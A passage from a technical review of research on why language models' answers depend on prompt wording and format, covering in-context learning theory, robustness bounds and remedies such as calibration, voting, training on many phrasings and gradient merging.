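Another experiment compared demonstrations that fit several rules with demonstrations that point to one. For example, "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "capital" and "largest city", while "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" fit only "largest city". The test itself instead asked Qwen3-235B to name the sport that a benchmark assigned to each country. When the demonstrations fit several rules, its accuracy fell from 26.5% with two demonstrations to 20.2% with eight. When they pointed to one rule, accuracy rose from 42.1% to 60.2%.

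In a similar task about people associated with companies, the clearer demonstrations also worked better, but accuracy with them fell from 94.0% after two demonstrations to 84.5% after eight. An ideal reasoner should not become less accurate when given more evidence about the task.

The researchers also trained small transformers on arithmetic tasks for which they could calculate the ideal answer. The networks learned from the demonstrations, but much more slowly than the theory's ideal reasoner. In one test, only a quarter of the demonstrations helped to distinguish between the tasks. After 16 demonstrations, the ideal reasoner gave the wrong tasks a total probability of 1.2%, while the networks' error was 28.7%. Their error fell to 4.8% after 64 demonstrations.

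The most important test measured ε, the gap between the network and the ideal, for increasingly unfamiliar instructions. A distance of 1 in this table is the typical distance between two familiar instructions in the embedding space:

| Distance from a familiar instruction | Gap with 1 demonstration | Gap with 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.253 | 0.192 |
| 1 | 0.323 | 0.459 |
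| 2 | 0.413 | 0.543 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.562 |

The gap is the largest difference between the probabilities that the network and an ideal reasoner give any answer, measured along the whole path from the familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one and averaged over five networks. It stayed small close to familiar wording, but from a distance of 1 onwards it was larger with 64 demonstrations than with one. With a gap of 0.459, the network could give the right answer a probability of only 0.54 when an ideal reasoner would be certain. So a real network may not recover from the unfamiliar instruction even after many demonstrations, though an ideal reasoner may need only a few extra.

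The claim that models count copied labels only once has weak support. Tong and colleagues trained transformers on prompts in which only the labels could reveal the task, then varied the number of labels and the number of distinct ones. Each extra distinct label shifted the networks' log-odds between two tasks by 0.0003, whereas it should have shifted an ideal reasoner's by about 2.6, given the probabilities built into the test. The effect of extra copies wasn't distinguishable from zero, but its estimate was larger (0.0012) and far less precise. The networks therefore barely responded to extra labels, whether distinct or copied.

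Familiar wording may be safer because a model's interpretation is more stable near it. The researchers gradually changed the embeddings of "Perform addition modulo 17" into those of the same instruction with "subtraction", and fed the intermediate vectors to Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model. The log-probability of the correct sum changed about 5.6 times as fast in the middle of the path as it did near the familiar addition instruction. In this case, small departures from known wording had little effect, but with larger ones the model's interpretation began to change quickly.

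### When the task itself is new

All of these results on instructions assume that the model already knows the intended task. A task that was absent from training has a prior probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise, so in this theory the model can use demonstrations only to identify a task it learned in training.

A new task may be a sequence of tasks the model has already learned. Tong and colleagues trained small transformers on three operations, with numbers that wrap around at 17: add 1, double, and subtract 3. In sequence, these turn x into 2x − 1, but the networks were never trained to do that as a single task. When asked for 2x − 1 directly, they had an error of about 0.96 with anything from 1 to 64 demonstrations, no better than the 0.94 of a uniform guess. When they carried out the three learned steps in order, the error fell from 0.456 with one demonstration to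 0.008 with 64. When two of the three steps were unfamiliar, the error was at least 0.865 however many demonstrations they had, so writing out the steps helped only when the networks had learned them.

This is only partly reassuring about a new kind of input. Suppose somebody describes a new sensor's output in words and numbers, as Zeng and colleagues did with their glove. Deciding which of two numbers is larger is a familiar task, even if the sensor's name is unfamiliar. An odd but consistent name should therefore do limited harm if the demonstrations are informative. The theory also fits the finding that real column names had less advantage over anonymous ones when a model had more labelled examples.

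When an encoder supplies the input as vectors, both the input and the instruction are unfamiliar to the model. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the model can judge how well each demonstration fits each known task, and a model that can't read the vectors can't do that. The large gaps for distant instructions suggest that we can't reliably predict how such a model would behave by extrapolating smoothly from its behavior on familiar text.

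The theory also depends on what counts as a task. A model that has never seen Kalamang can't have "translate Kalamang" among its known tasks, yet bilingual examples greatly improved its translations. Perhaps the known task is broader, such as "translate using the word pairs above". If tasks are defined that broadly, many new inputs would involve a known task, but it would be hard to predict which ones.

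### Learning a new function from a known family

A transformer can learn a linear function it hasn't seen from examples in its prompt, within limits. Garg and colleagues (2022) trained transformers from scratch on lists of numerical inputs and outputs. Each prompt used a new linear function, so the network had to infer the function from the examples. It predicted outputs for unseen functions about as well as least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, and it could still learn when the test prompts differed from the training prompts in some ways.

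Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) compared transformers with a simpler network on the same problem. The transformers performed better under mild shifts in the data, but both got worse under severe ones. In these experiments, each test function was new, but the models had trained on other linear functions.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, asked how the size of the network affects its tolerance of such shifts. They analysed a transformer with a single layer and a simplified, linear form of attention, the mechanism that relates different parts of a prompt to one another. Their bound on the error under the worst shift of a given size is:

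```
worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C1 × ρ × √(d/m) + C2 × ρ² / √N + a term of order 1/N
```

Here ρ is the distance between the expected distribution of functions and the shifted one, d is the number of values in each input, and N is the number of examples. The length of the vectors that each attention unit works with, m, represents the network's capacity. If the first penalty dominates, a network with four times the m can tolerate twice the shift. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the number of extra examples needed to make up for a shift grows with ρ².

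The bound only partly supports these rules. The second penalty doesn't depend on m, so the tolerable shift can't keep growing with √m indefinitely. More examples don't reduce the first penalty, and N would have to grow with ρ⁴ to keep the second constant.

The role of capacity also comes largely from an assumption. According to the paper's first lemma, the trained network does exactly what ridge regression does, a version of least squares that pulls the estimates towards zero:

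```
estimate = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy
```

X and y are the inputs and outputs of the examples, and λ depends on how noisy the examples are. The formula doesn't depend on m. The factor √(d/m) enters later in the proof, with the assumption that larger networks are less sensitive to changes in the function.

Simulations roughly matched the two rules. The tolerable shift grew as m to the power 0.453, compared with the predicted 0.5. The number of extra examples needed grew roughly as ρ², and larger networks needed fewer.

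Zhang and colleagues then tested 21 pretrained language models by flipping some of the labels in the demonstrations. They recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which each model still scored above 70%. With eight demonstrations, this share was 0.44 for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.51 for the 1.5-billion model and 0.59 for the 3-billion model. With four demonstrations, the share was slightly higher for the 3-billion model than for the 7-billion model (0.60 against 0.57).

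These numbers may not measure robust learning. Once half the labels in a two-class task are wrong, the demonstrations no longer show which class is which. A model that still scores above 70% must be relying on something else, such as the usual meanings of the labels ("SAFE" and "UNSAFE" in one task). The shares of flipped labels above 0.5 are also puzzling, because the researchers describe flipping at most half of the labels.

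Zhang and colleagues report that models that couldn't do the task with clean demonstrations had almost no tolerance for flipped labels. This follows partly from how tolerance is measured, since a model that scores below 70% with clean labels has already failed the test. Flipping labels is also quite different from shifting a distribution of linear functions, and they present the experiment only as a qualitative check.

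### How a small change spreads through the network

Prompts with the same meaning could also get different answers because the network represents them differently. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* analyses this with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line. Inside the network, each prompt produces a vector called a hidden state. If h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states of two prompts, then approximately:

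```
|change in the answer's log-probability| ≤ size of the gradient at h₀ × distance between h₀ and h₁
```

The gradient measures how strongly the log-probability responds to small changes in the hidden state. If its size is 0.1 and the hidden states are 20 apart, the log-probability can change by up to 2, which multiplies or divides the probability by about 7. The actual change may be much smaller, because it reaches this maximum only if the hidden state moves in the most harmful direction.

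The study calculated both quantities for 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates for multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. The paper contrasts this with an image classifier, whose layers mostly moved images of the same class closer together.

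That contrast is weaker than it looks. The researchers scaled the image vectors to the same length before measuring distances, but didn't scale the language models' hidden states. Hidden states often get longer from layer to layer, so the distance between two of them can grow even while their directions become more alike. A straight-line approximation also becomes less reliable as the points move apart, and a distance of 70 may be far too large for it.

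The researchers got more direct evidence by running one prompt through Qwen1.5-4B and, partway through the network, replacing its hidden state with that of another prompt with the same meaning. Before the replacement, the two prompts' log-probabilities for the right answer differed by 2.49 on average, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three-quarters of the way through to 0.73. This shows that the difference passes through the hidden states. But copying one prompt's state into the other should make their outputs more alike in almost any network, so the result doesn't explain why the states differed.

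The study also found that in all but two of the smallest models, the template explained more of the variation in the raw score for the next word than the question did. Templates didn't necessarily decide most of the answers, though, because a template that raises the scores of A, B, C and D equally doesn't change which answer the model chooses.

The formula doesn't include the training data, so it applies to familiar and unfamiliar wording alike. The paper's closest evidence on familiarity is a comparison of different changes to a prompt. In most cases, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. The paper suggests that typing errors most disrupt how the model splits words into fragments, whereas a paraphrase leaves most fragments unchanged.

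## What makes models less dependent on wording and format?

Engineers can correct for a prompt's wording while a model is in use, or train the model so that wording matters less. Corrections during use don't change the model's weights, but users have to repeat them for each new prompt, task or query. Training takes more work at the start but adds none afterwards.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost |
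|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The probabilities of the answers | Extra queries for each prompt, and access to the probabilities |
| Voting over phrasings | The final answer | One run of the model per phrasing, for every query |
| Prompt search | The prompt | A new search for each task |
| Training on many phrasings | The training data | A longer training run |
| Penalties for inconsistency | The training objective | The same, plus sets of prompts that share a right answer |
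| Gradient merging | How training combines the phrasings | The same, plus memory for one gradient per phrasing |

### Removing a bias towards one answer

A prompt can favour one answer before the model has seen the query. One correction, contextual calibration, measures this bias by replacing the query with an empty input such as "N/A". *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, describes it among the existing remedies.

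Suppose the shelter's prompt gives "slowly" a probability of 70% when the pet is "N/A", and 60% for a real cat. In its simplest form, the correction divides one by the other:

```
slowly:   0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86
quickly:  0.40 / 0.30 = 1.33
```

The corrected answer is "quickly", because the cat made "slowly" less likely than it was with no cat at all.

*Batch Calibration* (2023) replaces "N/A" with a batch of real queries and divides each answer's probability by its average over the batch. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, this made scores steadier across different demonstrations, demonstration orders, ten templates and several choices of label words, though a good template still helped.

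The batch method assumes that the answers should be about equally common. If 90 of the shelter's 100 pets wait a long time, a good model might give "slowly" an average probability of 85%. A pet with 80% for "slowly" would then score 0.80/0.85 = 0.94 for that answer and 0.20/0.15 = 1.33 for "quickly", so the correction would change an answer that was probably right. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies on eight models and 52 tasks, and found that calibration was very fragile when some answers were more common than others.

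### Asking several times, or asking better

Averaging a model's probabilities over several formats is another option. Users can't see the probabilities of many commercial models, so Seleznyov and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, two large models from early 2025, each question in several formats and took the most common answer. On ten tasks, this voting reduced the average format spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. Accuracy hardly changed. Without voting, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had a spread of 16.1 points.

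Taking a majority vote across phrasings of a prompt makes answers steadier, whether or not they are right. If each of five phrasings independently has an 80% chance of giving the right answer for an input, the majority is right 94% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

The same idea works on reward models that score a robot's progress on an instruction from video. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) averaged each score over five rewordings of the instruction, which reduced the inconsistency and the error.

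Prompt search looks for one prompt that works well, for example by swapping words and keeping the changes that help. Sclar and colleagues' results suggest that such small changes often don't lead to a better prompt. A search also can't help much if different items need different prompts, which is common.

### Training on many phrasings

Developers have long trained models on varied instructions. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) lists several examples from robotics, including RT-1, which learned from diverse phrasings, and DIAL, which used a vision-language model to write new instructions for recorded robot movements. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron language models on prompts that varied along six dimensions. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), this roughly halved how much results varied between prompts on tests of science, general knowledge, mathematics and programming.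 Tsai and colleagues' harmful rewrites are a harsher version of the same approach.

Briefly fine-tuning models on a small set of reformatted examples may not be enough to make them more robust. Seleznyov and colleagues tried this and found no improvement.

Sadrieh trained on a larger scale, using 48 datasets with about 417,000 items. The 11 test datasets contained kinds of task absent from the training data, such as choosing the more likely cause of an event. People had written several templates for each dataset. The four models were the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Sadrieh updated all the weights of the two small models, but trained only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) in the two large ones.

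The main score was Rouge-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's word sequence appears in the model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on varied phrasings gave the best average score on all four models, 1.4 to 5.9 points above training on each dataset's first template alone. Each added phrasing helped less than the one before. No single template matched the full set, even when Sadrieh picked the one that had scored best in an earlier run. The two small models had the same best template in only about 30% of datasets.

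Training on varied phrasings helped beyond the effect of the extra training steps it involves. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested this by training the small models on one template for five times as long. Llama 3.2 1B then scored 0.494, compared with 0.531 when trained on randomly mixed phrasings.

The thesis recommends shuffling the phrasings at random, while the paper favours using one phrasing per batch (the group of examples used for each update of the weights). The choice probably matters little, because Qwen3 8B's scores after nominally the same shuffled training differed more between the two works (0.599 in the thesis and 0.663 in the paper) than they did between arrangements within either work.

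Sadrieh and Štefánik also put four demonstrations in the prompts of the untrained models. Qwen3 8B's average rose from 0.434 to 0.660, and the gap between its best and worst templates shrank from 0.449 to 0.300. These results were slightly better than those from training on one template (0.634 and 0.337), but worse than the best results from training on many. For Llama 3.2 1B, demonstrations raised the average only to 0.192, compared with 0.479 after training on one template. Demonstrations therefore work well only for a model that is already capable, and they lengthen every prompt.

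Across the methods in the paper, the difference between scores on the best and worst templates was still large, at 40% to 57% of the average score, even after models were trained on many phrasings.

### A bad phrasing for one item is a good one for another

Sadrieh also asked whether some templates are bad for every item. The measure compares two gaps:

```
interaction share = 1 − (gap between the best and worst template overall)
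                        / (average gap between the best and worst template for one item)
```

In the earlier example of four pets and two formats, both formats scored 75%, so the overall gap is 0. Two of the four pets had a gap of 1, so the average gap per item is 0.5, and the interaction share is 100%.

Averaged over the datasets and models, 54% of the per-item variability came from particular combinations of phrasing and item. The average share was 41% for Qwen3 8B and 66% for Qwen3 0.6B. On the sentence endings of HellaSwag, the share was only 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly every item.

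This figure is a share of gaps, not of variance, and it can exaggerate how often answers change. If the model answers an item correctly with 14 of 15 templates and wrongly with the other, the item still counts as having the largest possible gap.

### Merging gradients that disagree

During training, each example yields a gradient, a number for every parameter (weight) that shows how strongly, and in which direction, changing it would affect the error. Ordinary training averages these numbers across examples. Sadrieh computed a separate gradient for each phrasing of the same items and found that at least two phrasings gave opposite signs for 57% of the parameters in Llama 3.2 1B and 63% in Llama 3.1 8B. Averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth.

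These figures are consistent with broad agreement between the phrasings, whose gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.54. If gradients were normally distributed with a similarity of 0.5, we would expect some conflict on 1 − 2/(k + 1) of the parameters, where k is the number of phrasings, or 60% for four phrasings and 67% for five. It would be useful to measure the conflict between different items in the same phrasing as a control, because it may be just as common.

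Sadrieh's merging rule, Prompt-TIES, first sets the smallest 20% of each phrasing's gradients to zero. For each parameter, it then elects the sign with the larger total and averages only the gradients that have this sign. Suppose three phrasings give one parameter the gradients +0.4, +0.2 and −0.5, and none is small enough to remove:

```
plain average:    (0.4 + 0.2 − 0.5) / 3 = 0.033
elected sign:     0.4 + 0.2 − 0.5 = +0.1, so positive
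merged gradient:  (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3
```

The merged gradient is nine times the plain average, because the third phrasing's gradient no longer offsets the other two. But the total that determined the sign was only +0.1. If the first step had removed the +0.2, the total would have been −0.1 and the merged gradient −0.5, so the parameter would have moved the other way. A second version, Prompt-DARE, removes gradients at random and scales up the rest.

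To measure the effect, Sadrieh calculated how much the score on one item varied across templates, counting only items that the model got right with at least one template. The table compares shuffled phrasings with Prompt-TIES. The last two columns use the ranking of options by probability instead of written answers:

| Model | Written answer, shuffled | Written answer, merged | Ranked options, shuffled | Ranked options, merged |
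|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.114 | 0.067 | 0.165 | 0.151 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.154 | 0.149 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.058 |

For written answers, merging roughly halved the variance in the two small, fully fine-tuned models. It lowered their average scores by 2.2 points (Llama) and 0.7 points (Qwen) compared with shuffled phrasings. The worst template's score barely changed, so the answers became more consistent without becoming more accurate. The large models gained little or nothing. Sadrieh suggests that a parameter-by-parameter rule doesn't suit the added weights of a LoRA adapter.

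With ranked options, the benefit of merging nearly disappears, and so does most of the large models' apparent advantage in stability. Sadrieh argues that ranking is too easy to reveal much difference. That is hard to accept because average accuracy was only 46% to 59%, compared with about 42% for random guessing on these datasets. Scores this close to guessing also make the ranked results a weak test of merging.

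A small sample suggests that merging made the models more consistent in which answers they chose, not mainly in how they wrote them. Sadrieh examined six items on which Llama 3.2 1B had been very inconsistent. The model always wrote one of the two allowed options, both before and after merging. After merging, it gave the same answer with every template for four of the six items, though one of those four answers was wrong.

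### Penalties for inconsistency

A more direct approach is to penalise a model during training when its answers differ between phrasings:

```
training loss = error on the answers + λ × difference between the answers to two phrasings
```

λ sets how much consistency counts. The penalty alone would be easy to satisfy in a useless way. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model trained only for consistency learned to answer "Yes" to every question about a medical image, and its accuracy fell to chance. The researchers then added the term for correct answers.

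Sadrieh tested an existing penalty of this type, PPCL, on the four models. On new items from the training tasks, PPCL gave Llama 3.2 1B the most consistent predictions of any method, with a disagreement score of 0.024, compared with 0.032 for shuffled phrasings. On new tasks, PPCL was less consistent than shuffled phrasings, scoring 0.088 against 0.084. The consistency the model had learned on its training tasks and templates didn't carry over.

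Llama 3.1 8B was an exception in the thesis, where PPCL gave it the lowest variance and the highest worst-template score of any method (0.563). Sadrieh and Štefánik didn't reproduce this result. In their runs, PPCL scored 0.470 on the worst template, compared with 0.519 for training on a single template.

CoIN, another existing method, pulls together the model's internal vectors for different phrasings of one item and pushes apart those for different items. This worked at the end of the answer, where CoIN applied it. The gap in similarity between same-item and different-item vectors there was between 0.74 and 0.79, while no other method exceeded 0.063. CoIN's advantage was much smaller at the end of the prompt, before the model starts to answer.

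Sadrieh then applied CoIN's penalty at the end of the prompt instead. The vectors there separated as intended, but the answers became no more consistent, and the average score fell by 0.4 points in Llama 3.2 1B and 4.4 points in Qwen3 0.6B. Similar internal vectors may accompany robustness without causing it.

Other studies are more favourable to training for consistency. *Flip-Flop Consistency* describes a method that trains only a few added vectors so that equivalent instructions have similar representations inside the network. This improved robustness to new phrasings. For the robot reward models, *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* found that penalising variance between rewordings improved both consistency and accuracy. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should train models for self-consistency much more widely, including training them not to be influenced by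 prompt length or irrelevant facts about the user.

### Giving the picture's content twice

Wording is only one thing that can go wrong when the input includes a picture. Training sets for vision-language models usually put most of the evidence in the picture, to make the model look at it. That leaves little to fall back on if the picture is unclear. Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, had models caption their own training pictures and added the captions to the text. They divide the information about an answer into four parts:

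```
total = shared by picture and text + only in the picture + only in the text
        + only in the combination
```

A caption should turn information found only in the picture into information shared by the picture and the text. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, small networks estimate how much information is shared, how much is in the picture or the text alone, and how much comes only from combining them. A filter then selects items whose evidence is mostly in the picture for captioning and leaves items that depend on the combination unchanged. When the researchers captioned videos from a humour dataset whose items depend on the combination, the shared information stayed at zero, and the captions mainly increased the information in the text alone.

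The estimates are doubtful. On a dataset of hateful memes, captions from SmolVLM, a small vision-language model, increased the estimated shared information by 243% in the training items, while random text increased it by 23%. But in the validation items, the captions increased it by 40% and random text by 42%.

The filter doesn't work for open-ended questions, so for general training Ryan and colleagues simply captioned a quarter or half of all items. They then used HallusionBench, a test with misleading or ambiguous pictures and questions. These are the changes after captioning half the items, relative to the same models trained without captions:

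| | SmolVLM (three sizes) | LLaVA-OneVision (two sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +4.0% | +2.5% |
| Errors caused by the picture | −38.3% | −6.5% |
| Errors caused by the language | +15.2% | −6.8% |
| Errors caused by both | +42.9% | +4.8% |
| Consistency | +16.8% | +5.5% |

SmolVLM made fewer picture errors but more errors of the other two kinds, probably because it now relied more on the text. Ma and Lin's relabelling instead teaches a model to use whichever input the question asks about. Adding more captions isn't always better. With LLaVA-OneVision, captioning a quarter of the items reduced picture errors by 34.4%, far more than captioning half did.

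The researchers also added noise to photographs and randomly changed characters in questions, at five levels of severity. Models trained with captions generally lost a smaller share of their accuracy, though damaged questions still reduced it. Results on undamaged general tests were mixed. The largest model's score on TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs, fell from 43.0 to 27.2 when a quarter of the items had captions, but was 42.6 when half did. Such swings suggest large chance differences between training runs.

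In a separate test on the memes, SmolVLM grew more stable as the share of captioned items rose, except when all of them were captioned. For that case, the researchers report a "catastrophic" relative change of −4.07 in performance under damage. A relative change in accuracy can't be lower than −1, so the figure may be a percentage, and a 4% loss would not be catastrophic.

### Which remedies suit a new kind of input?

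None of the tests in this section used an unseen modality. Sadrieh's experiments and the comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues used only text. The robot and medical studies also used images, but the models could already process images, and the studies varied only the instructions. Self-captioning and the rationales that Huang and colleagues added to demonstrations were tested on familiar kinds of photograph, and Ma and Lin's relabelling was tested on ordinary pictures and sounds.

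Two remedies from earlier experiments come closer, because researchers tested them on modalities left out of training. One is TAMML's summaries and rewriting, and the other is practice on photographs with invented colour schemes.

Voting would be the easiest remedy to try on a new sensor, because it needs only several descriptions of the same reading. Calibration is harder to transfer because it needs an empty input. "N/A" can serve as one in a sentence, but a row of zeros from a cat's step counter is a real reading that probably means the cat is asleep.
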